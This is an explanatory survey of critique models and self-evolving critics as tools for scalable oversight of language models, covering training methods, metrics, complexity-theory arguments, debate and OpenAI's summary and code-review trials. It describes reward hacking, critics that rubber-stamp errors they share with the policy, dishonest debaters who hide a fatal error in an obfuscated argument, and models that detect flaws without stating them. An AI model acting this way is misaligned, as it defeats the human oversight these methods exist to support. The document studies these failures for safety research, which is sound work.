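# Self-generated critiques and self-evolving critics for overseeing language models

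## What critiques are for and how critics are trained

A large language model can read an answer and write down what is wrong with it. Developers use this ability to help people supervise language models, including the model that wrote the answer, and some developers train models specifically to find faults. The interest comes from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chat assistants.

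*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Then they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. These steps measure which answers people prefer, not whether an answer is true or a program works, so the method works only to the extent that people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

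McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, note that people typically find it faster and easier to judge an answer than to write an ideal one, and that RLHF takes advantage of this. They expect even seasoned experts to stop being reliable judges as models improve. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two tasks where judging is already hard: finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. If evaluators regularly miss some kind of error, training can favour answers that look good but contain it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing the task better.

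The field that works on this problem, scalable oversight, develops methods for supervising a model on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A tool that only saves reviewers time would help when oversight is limited, but it might not help a reviewer who cannot follow the work at all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers both situations by defining the problem as getting a reliable reward signal for training when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised.

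*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that picking better judges and giving them better software will probably not be enough, because human judgement has limits that no interface removes. Critiques are a modest next step, in which a model points out a possible fault and a person checks it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state the underlying assumption that evaluating the assistance must be simpler than evaluating the original answer. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out should take less work than finding it.

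### The parts, in one example

The policy is the model that is being trained or whose answers are being examined. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, often with the location of the error and a correction. A critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. A judge is a person or model that gives a verdict or a score, with or without reading critiques. A refinement is a new version of an answer, written after reading a critique of the old one.

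Saunders and colleagues give a short example that includes a task, an answer, a critique, a judgement of the critique and a refinement. The task is to summarise the setting of a story in which a narrator describes a quiet king who never seems to give orders and does every job himself. The passage ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The policy's answer describes a medieval kingdom, a good and active king, and a child narrator who wonders why this king is so different. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A judge marks the critique as helpful. The refinement places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft and changes nothing else.

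A reader who had skimmed the story would probably have accepted the first answer, but with the critique they can tell whether it is right by checking the last few words of the passage.

The example also carries a yes/no label for whether the answer has a flaw, which Saunders and colleagues call critiqueability. They treat this label separately from writing the critique. They also distinguish refinement that uses a critique from "direct refinement", where the model tries to improve the old answer without seeing a critique. Direct refinement is the natural control, because if it works just as well, the critique added nothing.

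*Critique-RL* (2025) draws a related distinction between discriminability, which is skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, and helpfulness, which is skill at giving feedback that leads to a better answer. A critic may have one without the other. For example, it may reject a wrong proof for a bad reason, or offer sensible-sounding advice on a proof that needed none.

Critique formats vary in strictness. McAleese and colleagues' critic attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter format for mathematics, defining a critique as a triple $c = (\mathbf{e}, l, t)$. $\mathbf{e}$ is a series of comments on the individual steps, $l$ is a conclusion that gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step (or −1 if there is none), and $t$ is a corrected solution. A program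 can score critiques in this format by comparing the verdict, the step number and the corrected solution's final answer with known values.

The critic and the policy may be the same model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this self-critique in their benchmark *RealCritic*, as opposed to cross-critique, where the answers come from other models. They point out that in self-critique the writer and the checker share the same knowledge and possibly the same biases. A blind spot is a kind of error that a critic systematically misses. If the policy has the same blind spot, the result can be a false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim.

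### Three uses of a critique

A critique can inform a human evaluator, who reads it alongside the answer, checks the points raised, and then gives a rating or verdict. Because the evaluator makes the final decision, a mistaken critique may only waste some time. But critics sometimes hallucinate problems, and a hurried evaluator may believe them.

A critique can also improve an answer directly, without a person reading the critique. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Self-Refine method, in which a single model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for as many rounds as the user wants. The method involves no training, so the model itself does not change.

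The remaining use of critiques is to supply a reward for training the policy, most simply by turning the critic's verdict into a number. Critiques can also make the reward more detailed. RELC, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses them to split one score for a whole answer into scores for its segments. Errors in the critique matter more here than in the other uses, where a bad critique of a summary spoils only that summary. A blind spot in the reward affects every training step and pushes the policy towards answers that contain the missed error.

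### Four sources of a critic's skill

A critic can learn to imitate critiques that people wrote, as Saunders and colleagues' critic did. People can also rate critiques that a model wrote, as McAleese and colleagues had contractors do. In both cases the critic learns from people what counts as a fault, so the limits of human evaluators still apply, though perhaps less severely if critiques really are easier to judge than answers.

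A stronger model can replace the human writers. Developers have used GPT-4 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models, to write critiques for training weaker critics. Tang and colleagues object that relying on people or stronger models limits the quality of the critiques to the supervisor's ability, and that the labels or model calls cost money. Their third objection, the most serious for scalable oversight, is that the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from.

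The critic can instead learn from critiques it wrote itself, after an outside check has helped sort good from bad. An outside check is any signal the model did not produce, such as an answer key, a test suite, an outcome in an environment or a human verdict. A self-evolving critic is one trained for one or more rounds on critiques it generated and filtered itself. One example is SCRIT, by Tang and colleagues, in which the model reads a reference solution while it writes its training critiques. They describe the cycle as free of external supervision. Nobody supplies the critiques, but the correct solutions and known answers still come from outside the critic.

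Finally, the critic can learn from its own critiques or scores with no outside check. Huang and colleagues describe such a loop by Yuan and colleagues. The model answers newly created prompts several times and scores its own answers. The next version of the model trains on pairs of better- and worse-scored answers, and the cycle repeats. Such a loop can draw only on the generation–verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when it uses its own checking to select them. It is also vulnerable to rubber-stamping, where a critic approves a wrong answer without really checking it, because the approved error goes straight into the next round of training data.

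### Training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. Given an input $x$ and a good output $y$, the developer adjusts the model to make each token of $y$ more probable given $x$ and the tokens before it. For a critic, $x$ is a question with an answer, and $y$ is a good critique of that answer. The loss covers only $y$, so the critic does not learn to reproduce flawed answers. SFT uses no negative examples.

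A reward model gives an answer, or a critique, a single number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, the developers made one by taking a fine-tuned language model, removing its last layer and training it to output a score. The training data are usually pairs in which someone preferred one output to the other. If the model gives the two outputs scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

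$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the model has just produced itself. Many of the critics in later sections train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of outputs, and each output's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

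$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Say a critic writes four critiques of one answer, and only one of them earns a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful critique gets an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58 each. Had two of the four succeeded, each success would have received only +1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group gives the model nothing to learn from, apart from a separate penalty term that keeps it close to a reference model. A critic therefore gains nothing from errors that it never catches in any sample. (In reinforcement learning "critic" also has an older meaning, a model that estimates future reward and writes no text. GRPO does without that kind of critic.)

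Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from preference pairs, like a reward model, but skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective as a loss on the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

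Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen starting copy, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO suits loops where a model labels its own data because the formula doesn't require a person to have chosen $y_w$.

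### Metrics

Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, of which 40 contain an error.

| | Critic reports an error | Critic reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 solutions with an error | 24 | 16 |
| 60 correct solutions | 6 | 54 |

Precision is the share of the critic's reports that are right, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of the real errors that it reports, here 24 of 40, or 60%. A critic that makes more reports tends to gain recall and lose precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 69%.

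Some papers on critics use the name F1 for a different measure. Tang and colleagues follow ProcessBench, an error-finding benchmark, and take the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They count a wrong solution as a success only if the critic finds the first wrong step and supplies a right correction. If the critic in the table does both for 18 of its 24 catches, its accuracies are 45% (18 of 40) and 90% (54 of 60), and this F1 is 60%. The two measures can differ greatly. A critic that reports an error in every solution has a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%, for an ordinary F1 of 57%, but its accuracy on correct solutions is zero, so its ProcessBench-style F1 is also zero.

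AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a critic or judge gives a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two flawed answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The flawed answer scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC can be calculated without a cut-off for what counts as suspicious, but a user who needs a cut-off has to choose it some other way.

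None of these numbers measures whether the critique's explanation makes sense, except where a correction is part of the score. In *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues argue that a critic can reach the right verdict with a useless analysis, so they score a critique by the correction that follows it. The critic writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and critique-correction accuracy is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. This accuracy needs to be compared with the share of solutions that were right at first. If 50 of 100 solutions start out right, and the critic fixes 20 of the wrong ones and breaks 5 of the right ones, the accuracy is 65%, a net gain of 15 points. A model can also score well by ignoring the solution and solving the problem from scratch, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to catch this.

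Measuring critique-correction accuracy requires an answer key. For tasks without one, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses "critique utility", the proportion of refinements that a judge prefers to the original answer. If a critique leads to five refinements and the judge prefers three of them, its utility is 0.6. The judge may prefer a refinement because it reads better, not because it is more correct.

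## Theory: when checking is easier than answering, and what a closed loop can gain

One mistake can invalidate a proof or make a program insecure, so a critic only has to find one, while the policy has to get everything right. Suppose an answer has 100 steps and the policy gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer will be right only about 37% of the time. When it is wrong, a critic can show this by pointing to one bad step, and the person reading the critique has one step to check instead of 100. Jan Leike, who worked on critiques with Saunders at OpenAI, described the general principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* as evaluation being easier than generation.

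This advantage is limited to finding flaws, though. A valid critique shows that an answer is flawed, but to accept an answer because the critic found nothing, a person needs some reason to think the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains yes/no problems where a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. Most complexity theorists believe NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

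3-SAT, one of the test tasks in Saunders and colleagues' paper, is a standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. The task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. With 50 variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, but checking one of them takes a single pass through the formula. A critique is even shorter, because it only has to name one clause that the values don't satisfy.

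In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use an analogy that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, which treats the human supervisor as a polynomial-time computer and the model as a computer with unlimited power. They ask which problems the human can reliably solve by interacting with the model. If the model only imitates human demonstrations, the human can solve problems in P, since people have to solve a problem before they can demonstrate the solution. With RLHF, the human can solve problems in NP and co-NP (where "no" answers have proofs that are easy to check), because the model finds the solution and people only verify it.

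Critiques take supervision one level higher, to a class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Its typical problem asks whether a question $q$ has an answer $a$ that survives every possible critique $c$:

$$\exists a \; \forall c : V(q, a, c) = 1$$

Here $V$ is the human's check, which returns 1 when the critique fails to identify a real flaw. The human only has to recognise a valid critique, not judge the whole answer. Adding critiques of critiques gives the next level, and so on. Debate, the 2018 proposal in which two models argue before a human judge, corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

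Saunders and colleagues place several training methods on this scale:

| Training method | What people contribute | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | Answers | 0 |
| RLHF | Judgements of answers | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Judgements of critiques | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Judgements of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | 2 |
| Iterative refinement | Edits to answers | 0 |

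Iterative refinement is at the bottom because people edit the answers. Saunders and colleagues expect it to become less useful as models become more powerful, since a person's ability to improve the answer limits the method.

The analogy describes what a supervisor could achieve with an ideal critic. In the formula, $\forall c$ covers every possible critique, but a trained critic writes only some of them. If the critic has a blind spot for a certain kind of error, it won't write the critiques that would expose that error, so a flawed answer can pass. Human checkers also make mistakes, and a person who believes an invalid critique will reject a good answer.

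A critic may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain the fault. Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people do easily but struggle to justify for a particular photo. They distinguish between generating answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing answers. They expect discrimination to be at least as strong as each of the other two abilities, but see no clear order between generation and critique. For example, criticising a poor story plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone who can smile well for a camera may not be able to say why another person's smile looks false.

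This matters for training because, even if a policy can produce a good answer, people may reward a worse one when the critic cannot explain why it is worse. Saunders and colleagues warn that optimising against such a critic would produce misleading answers.

They also describe a case where critiques do better than direct judgements. Suppose no human knows about a common security vulnerability. People labelling code as safe or unsafe would miss it every time, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to avoid it. But a critic might describe the vulnerability, and people might be able to confirm it after reading the description.

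### Where the advantage disappears

Saunders and colleagues use hashes to show that how much easier checking is than answering depends on the problem. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. The usual way to check a claimed hash is to compute it again, which amounts to redoing the task. Finding a file that produces a given hash is very hard, but checking a proposed file is easy.

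They also doubt that a hard question can always be broken into easier ones. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A critic can break the plan into parts, but some parts are as hard to judge as the whole plan.

A critic can also miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a policy gives the wrong birth year for an obscure nineteenth-century mayor. If the critic never learned the year and has no document to consult, thinking longer will not reveal the right one. It might notice that the year contradicts something else in the answer, but it would miss an error that fits with the rest. The complexity analogy leaves this case out because, in it, the model has unlimited computing power and the problem statement contains everything needed to work out the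 answer.

The most awkward case for debate and critiques is when the critic can tell that an argument is wrong but nobody can find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

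Testing whether a number is prime is a clear example. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. Fast algorithms can show that $x$ is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{x}$ into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of $x$.

Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Finding it requires knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies, and if the ranges are well chosen, both debaters may be unable to work that out. An opponent who picks a range at random has a 1% chance of exposing the error. The opponent could say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a judge who accepted that objection would also have to accept it against correct long arguments. In this example the judge could run a primality test, but most long arguments have no such shortcut.

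In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose rules under which the opponent does not have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into parts, but the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is right. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is inaccurate. If no efficient procedure can distinguish the false claim from the true ones, the prover cannot tell which estimate to attack either, so obfuscation brings little benefit. This result holds only for some arguments. One requirement is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The primality argument is not stable, because one false claim in 100 overturns it. Irving lists further requirements in a forum comment, including that the prover knows how to answer the claims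 correctly. Honest debaters therefore have a way to win when a stable argument exists, but whether most important questions have one remains open.

### Measuring what a model gains from its own checks

Even without a human in the loop, a policy can produce several answers, score them itself and keep the best. The generation–verification gap measures how much this helps. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $u(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy's accuracy is the average of $u$ over questions and answers:

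$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[u(x,y)]$$

The model's own check gives each answer a weight $w(x,y)$, which may be 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", or something in between. Selection then produces a new distribution over answers, and the gap is the change in accuracy:

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y'|x)\,w(x,y')}, \qquad \text{gap} = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$$

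For a single question, the gap equals $\text{Cov}(u,w)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, the covariance between being right and being kept, divided by the average weight. It is positive only if the check favours right answers over wrong ones. A critic that approves everything gives every answer the same weight, so its gap is zero. The gap is also zero on any question that the policy always gets wrong, because there is no right answer to select. If the check favours wrong answers, the gap is negative and selection lowers accuracy.

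*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap for several model families. It reports that one version of the gap grows steadily with pre-training compute, though individual models vary a good deal. The figures below are relative gaps for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The relative gap is the gain in accuracy divided by the room left for improvement, so 5% means that selection closed about a twentieth of the distance to a perfect score.

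| Model size (parameters) | Multiple-choice check | Written reasoning, then yes/no | Written reasoning, then a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62% | −0.07% | −0.01% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36% | 1.04% | 0.95% |
| 4 billion | 4.55% | 2.26% | 2.14% |
| 7 billion | 7.46% | 3.98% | 1.84% |
| 14 billion | −6.09% | 1.79% | 1.69% |
| 32 billion | −2.30% | 3.07% | 1.84% |
| 72 billion | 4.61% | 3.43% | 2.47% |

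The smallest model gained nothing from any of the checks. The 14-billion-parameter model did worse when it selected answers with the multiple-choice check, although both kinds of written reasoning helped it. Combining all three checks still left it with a gap of −5.60%. The same combination gave the 7-billion-parameter model a gap of 9.12%, better than any single check. A developer would need an answer key, or some other outside check, to find out whether a model's own checks helped, hurt or made no difference.

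These models are older and fairly small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The change of sign is more informative, because it shows that size alone does not determine whether a model's self-checking is safe to train on.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

If selection produces better answers, a developer can train the policy on them so that it gives such answers without sampling and checking each time. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this "sharpening", a term for any process that shifts a base model towards the responses it scores most highly itself. The score, or "self-reward", may come from the model acting as a judge or from the probability it assigns to the whole response.

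A language model can need training to produce the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time and a likely first token does not always lead to the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and miss the most likely complete answer.

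With two tokens this is easy to fix, but a long answer has far too many possible versions to compare. The developer can instead sample some answers, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train on them. Huang, Block and colleagues interpret the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence of "hidden knowledge", meaning that the model's score for an answer tracks its quality, but finding high-scoring answers takes a lot of computation. Saunders and colleagues similarly describe the gap between generating and discriminating as computational, because a policy can close it by sampling many answers and using the discriminator to choose among them.

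Sharpening can therefore produce answers that the model almost never gave before. A model that can apply the rules of arithmetic can work out sums it has never seen, check them and learn to do them more reliably. But a closed loop draws only on the starting model, the questions and random sampling. If none of these contains the mayor's birth year, the loop can't learn it and may make the model more confident in a wrong one.

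### A constructed example of filtering

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on every question a policy is right 60% of the time, makes a random slip 26.7% of the time and makes a systematic error 13.3% of the time. A slip might be a dropped minus sign, and a systematic error might occur because the model learned the wrong conditions for applying a theorem. The critic is the same model. It accepts 90% of right answers and only 10% of slips, but it also accepts 90% of systematic errors because it has the same flaw that caused them.

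Out of 1,000 answers, the critic accepts 540 that are right, about 27 slips and 120 systematic errors. That makes 687 accepted answers, of which 78.6% are right. Assume that retraining makes the policy reproduce this mix exactly, and that the critic does not change. Repeating the process gives:

| | Right | Slips | Systematic errors | Share the critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 68.7% |
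| After round 1 | 78.6% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 86.9% |
| After round 2 | 81.5% | 0.4% | 18.1% | 89.6% |
| Limit | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% | 90.0% |

The loop removes almost all the slips in two rounds and gains little after that. It starts with 4.5 right answers for every systematic error, and because the critic accepts both at the same rate, that ratio never changes. Accuracy therefore approaches a limit of $4.5/5.5$, or 81.8%, where every remaining error is systematic. Systematic errors rise from 13.3% to 18.2% of answers because the slips no longer make up part of the total.

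The critic's acceptance rate would misrepresent this progress. It rises to 90%, and about four in five of the answers the critic still rejects at the end are correct. Someone who saw only the critic's verdicts could not tell that nearly one answer in five was a false agreement between policy and critic.

Small changes in the share of systematic errors the critic accepts have large effects over many rounds. If it accepted 80% of them instead of 90%, accuracy would reach about 94% after ten rounds and eventually approach 100%. If it accepted 95%, a slightly higher rate than for right answers, accuracy would rise at first and then fall, and by round 28 systematic errors would outnumber right answers.

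An outside check can let the loop improve again even if the check is far from perfect. Suppose a test suite catches half of the systematic errors that get past the critic and never rejects a right answer. The ratio of right answers to systematic errors would then double each round, from 4.5 to 9 to 18, and accuracy after two rounds would be about 94%.

This example simplifies real training. The invented critic is very good at finding slips, and its first round closes 47% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 9% or less for the Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Real errors also don't divide neatly into slips and systematic errors. And a self-evolving critic changes between rounds, so it might lose its blind spot, or it might learn from its own approvals to accept systematic errors more often.

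### How far researchers expect oversight to reach

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving helped propose AI debate in 2018 and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit. Yudkowsky has warned for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. They began by taking turns stating their beliefs, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

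According to the *Transcript* by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky opened by claiming that superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. The claim is partly about institutions, so a theorem about debate would not refute it. Someone would still have to turn the theorem into a training method, apply it correctly and notice if it failed.

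*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, sets out what debate would need to solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding a model for the right things. People would have to provide good input, someone would have to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, and developers would need guarantees that training had explored enough strategies. The sketch argues that solving outer alignment and continuing to train the model during use would also make it pursue the intended goals well enough in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous.

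Irving also does not think that AI companies have this problem under control. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, writes that Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If that is right, a critic's success on problems that people can check may be weak evidence of how it will perform on harder ones. When Reed asked when it would be right to slow down AI development, Irving answered "Now", according to the podcast transcript.

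Paul Christiano, who worked on both debate and the obfuscated arguments problem, takes a position between the two. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Relying on AI systems for this would mean using critics on the kind of question where people are least able to tell whether a critique is right.

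Experiments have done little so far to settle the disagreement. Irving says most oversight studies since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He wants more trials with human participants and datasets built to provoke it.

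## Trials in which people evaluate answers with a model's critiques

OpenAI ran two of the best-known trials in which people evaluated answers with a model's critiques, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. In both, evaluators found more faults when they had the critiques. The evidence that they also reached better verdicts is weaker.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues chose a task that people can do without help, summarising one aspect of a story or article. Paid labellers first wrote summaries, and a model trained on these wrote more. Labellers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries. A model trained on these critiques wrote its own, and labellers marked each one as helpful or not. The final model learned all of these tasks together by imitation. Because one model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, the critic and the policy had the same knowledge.

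The trial used passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote both an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot. One labeller reviewed each summary with help and another without, which makes six conditions. The labellers had to list as many faults as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed.

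Assisted labellers saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, ordered by its predictions of how helpful they would be. The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so some could be worthless. Labellers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

Labellers who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults and spent about as long on each summary. They found faults in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

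A longer list of faults is weak evidence that the model's critiques help, since labellers may have accepted bad suggestions. The misleading summaries allow a better test, because the labeller who planted each flaw also wrote the critique that would expose it and later checked whether anyone else had found it. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it (each ±5 points). The labellers who planted the flaws also judged the other critiques, and accepted as valid 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. With help, the average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

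People still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and several features of the trial probably made the critiques look more useful than they would be elsewhere. The instructions encouraged skimming. The biggest increase was in minor complaints, mostly about missing content. The critic had also learned from the same pool of labellers. Saunders and colleagues describe the result as using a model to make labellers more careful, which is useful but different from showing people flaws they could not have found themselves.

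In an earlier version of the trial, they varied the number of critiques:

| | Faults listed per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| 4 critiques | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| 8 critiques | 1.31 | 6.3 |

The researchers had also tried a task closer to RLHF, in which people say which of two answers is better. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether critiques brought one person's judgement closer to it. Critiques written by people helped significantly. The model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling. The trial they published, in which people list faults, is further from RLHF's training signal.

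The same model also used its critiques to rewrite its own summaries. These rewrites seemed better than ones made without a critique, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. When the model could also write several rewrites without a critique and pick the best, those looked at least as good, so the critiques may have added no benefit for the same amount of compute.

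Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Labellers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the worst models' summaries.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how often a model can tell that an answer is bad but cannot say why. They compared three ways of using one model:

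1. **Generator (G).** The model writes one answer.
2. **Discriminator (D).** The model writes two answers and estimates the probability that each contains a flaw. The answer with the lower probability wins.
3. **Critique (C).** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is. The answer with the less serious fault wins.

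People then compare the selected answer with an ordinary one from the same model. G wins 50% of these comparisons by definition. A perfect selector would win 75%, because half the time the better of the two answers is also the comparison answer, which counts as a tie. If D does better than C, the model can detect differences in quality that its critiques do not convey.

On summaries, D did better than C, and the gap was about the same for models of all sizes. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also became better at detecting flaws. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but C still seemed to fall short of D. D also did better on 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the previous section, but C did better on addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

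Part of the reason is that the comparison favours C. A person (or, in the synthetic tasks, a program) checks every critique, so the critic can guess at a fault and have the guess confirmed or rejected, while D gets no such help. But D can also do well for reasons largely unrelated to unstated flaws, such as recognising the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. The results fit the idea that models can detect flaws they do not state, but they do not show how many.

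### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues used Python code instead of summaries and reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family. To get training code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it during code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times. The critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

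The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with reinforcement learning.

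The inserted bugs did much of the work. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed far more when they had a description of a known bug in front of them. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because the reward model had learned from noisier rankings. What improved this critic was therefore largely the contractors' knowledge of where the bugs were. (Some later projects have a model insert the bugs instead.)

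A critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets the user choose the balance. It forces the critic to start quoting a piece of the code, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation from each of these, and repeats this for four rounds in total, which gives 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

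$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted pieces of code, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each one. Suppose one critique has a score of 2.0 and quotes two pieces, and another has a score of 1.4 and quotes five. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Nobody knows which setting is best for RLHF, because finding out would mean collecting a separate set of training data for each.

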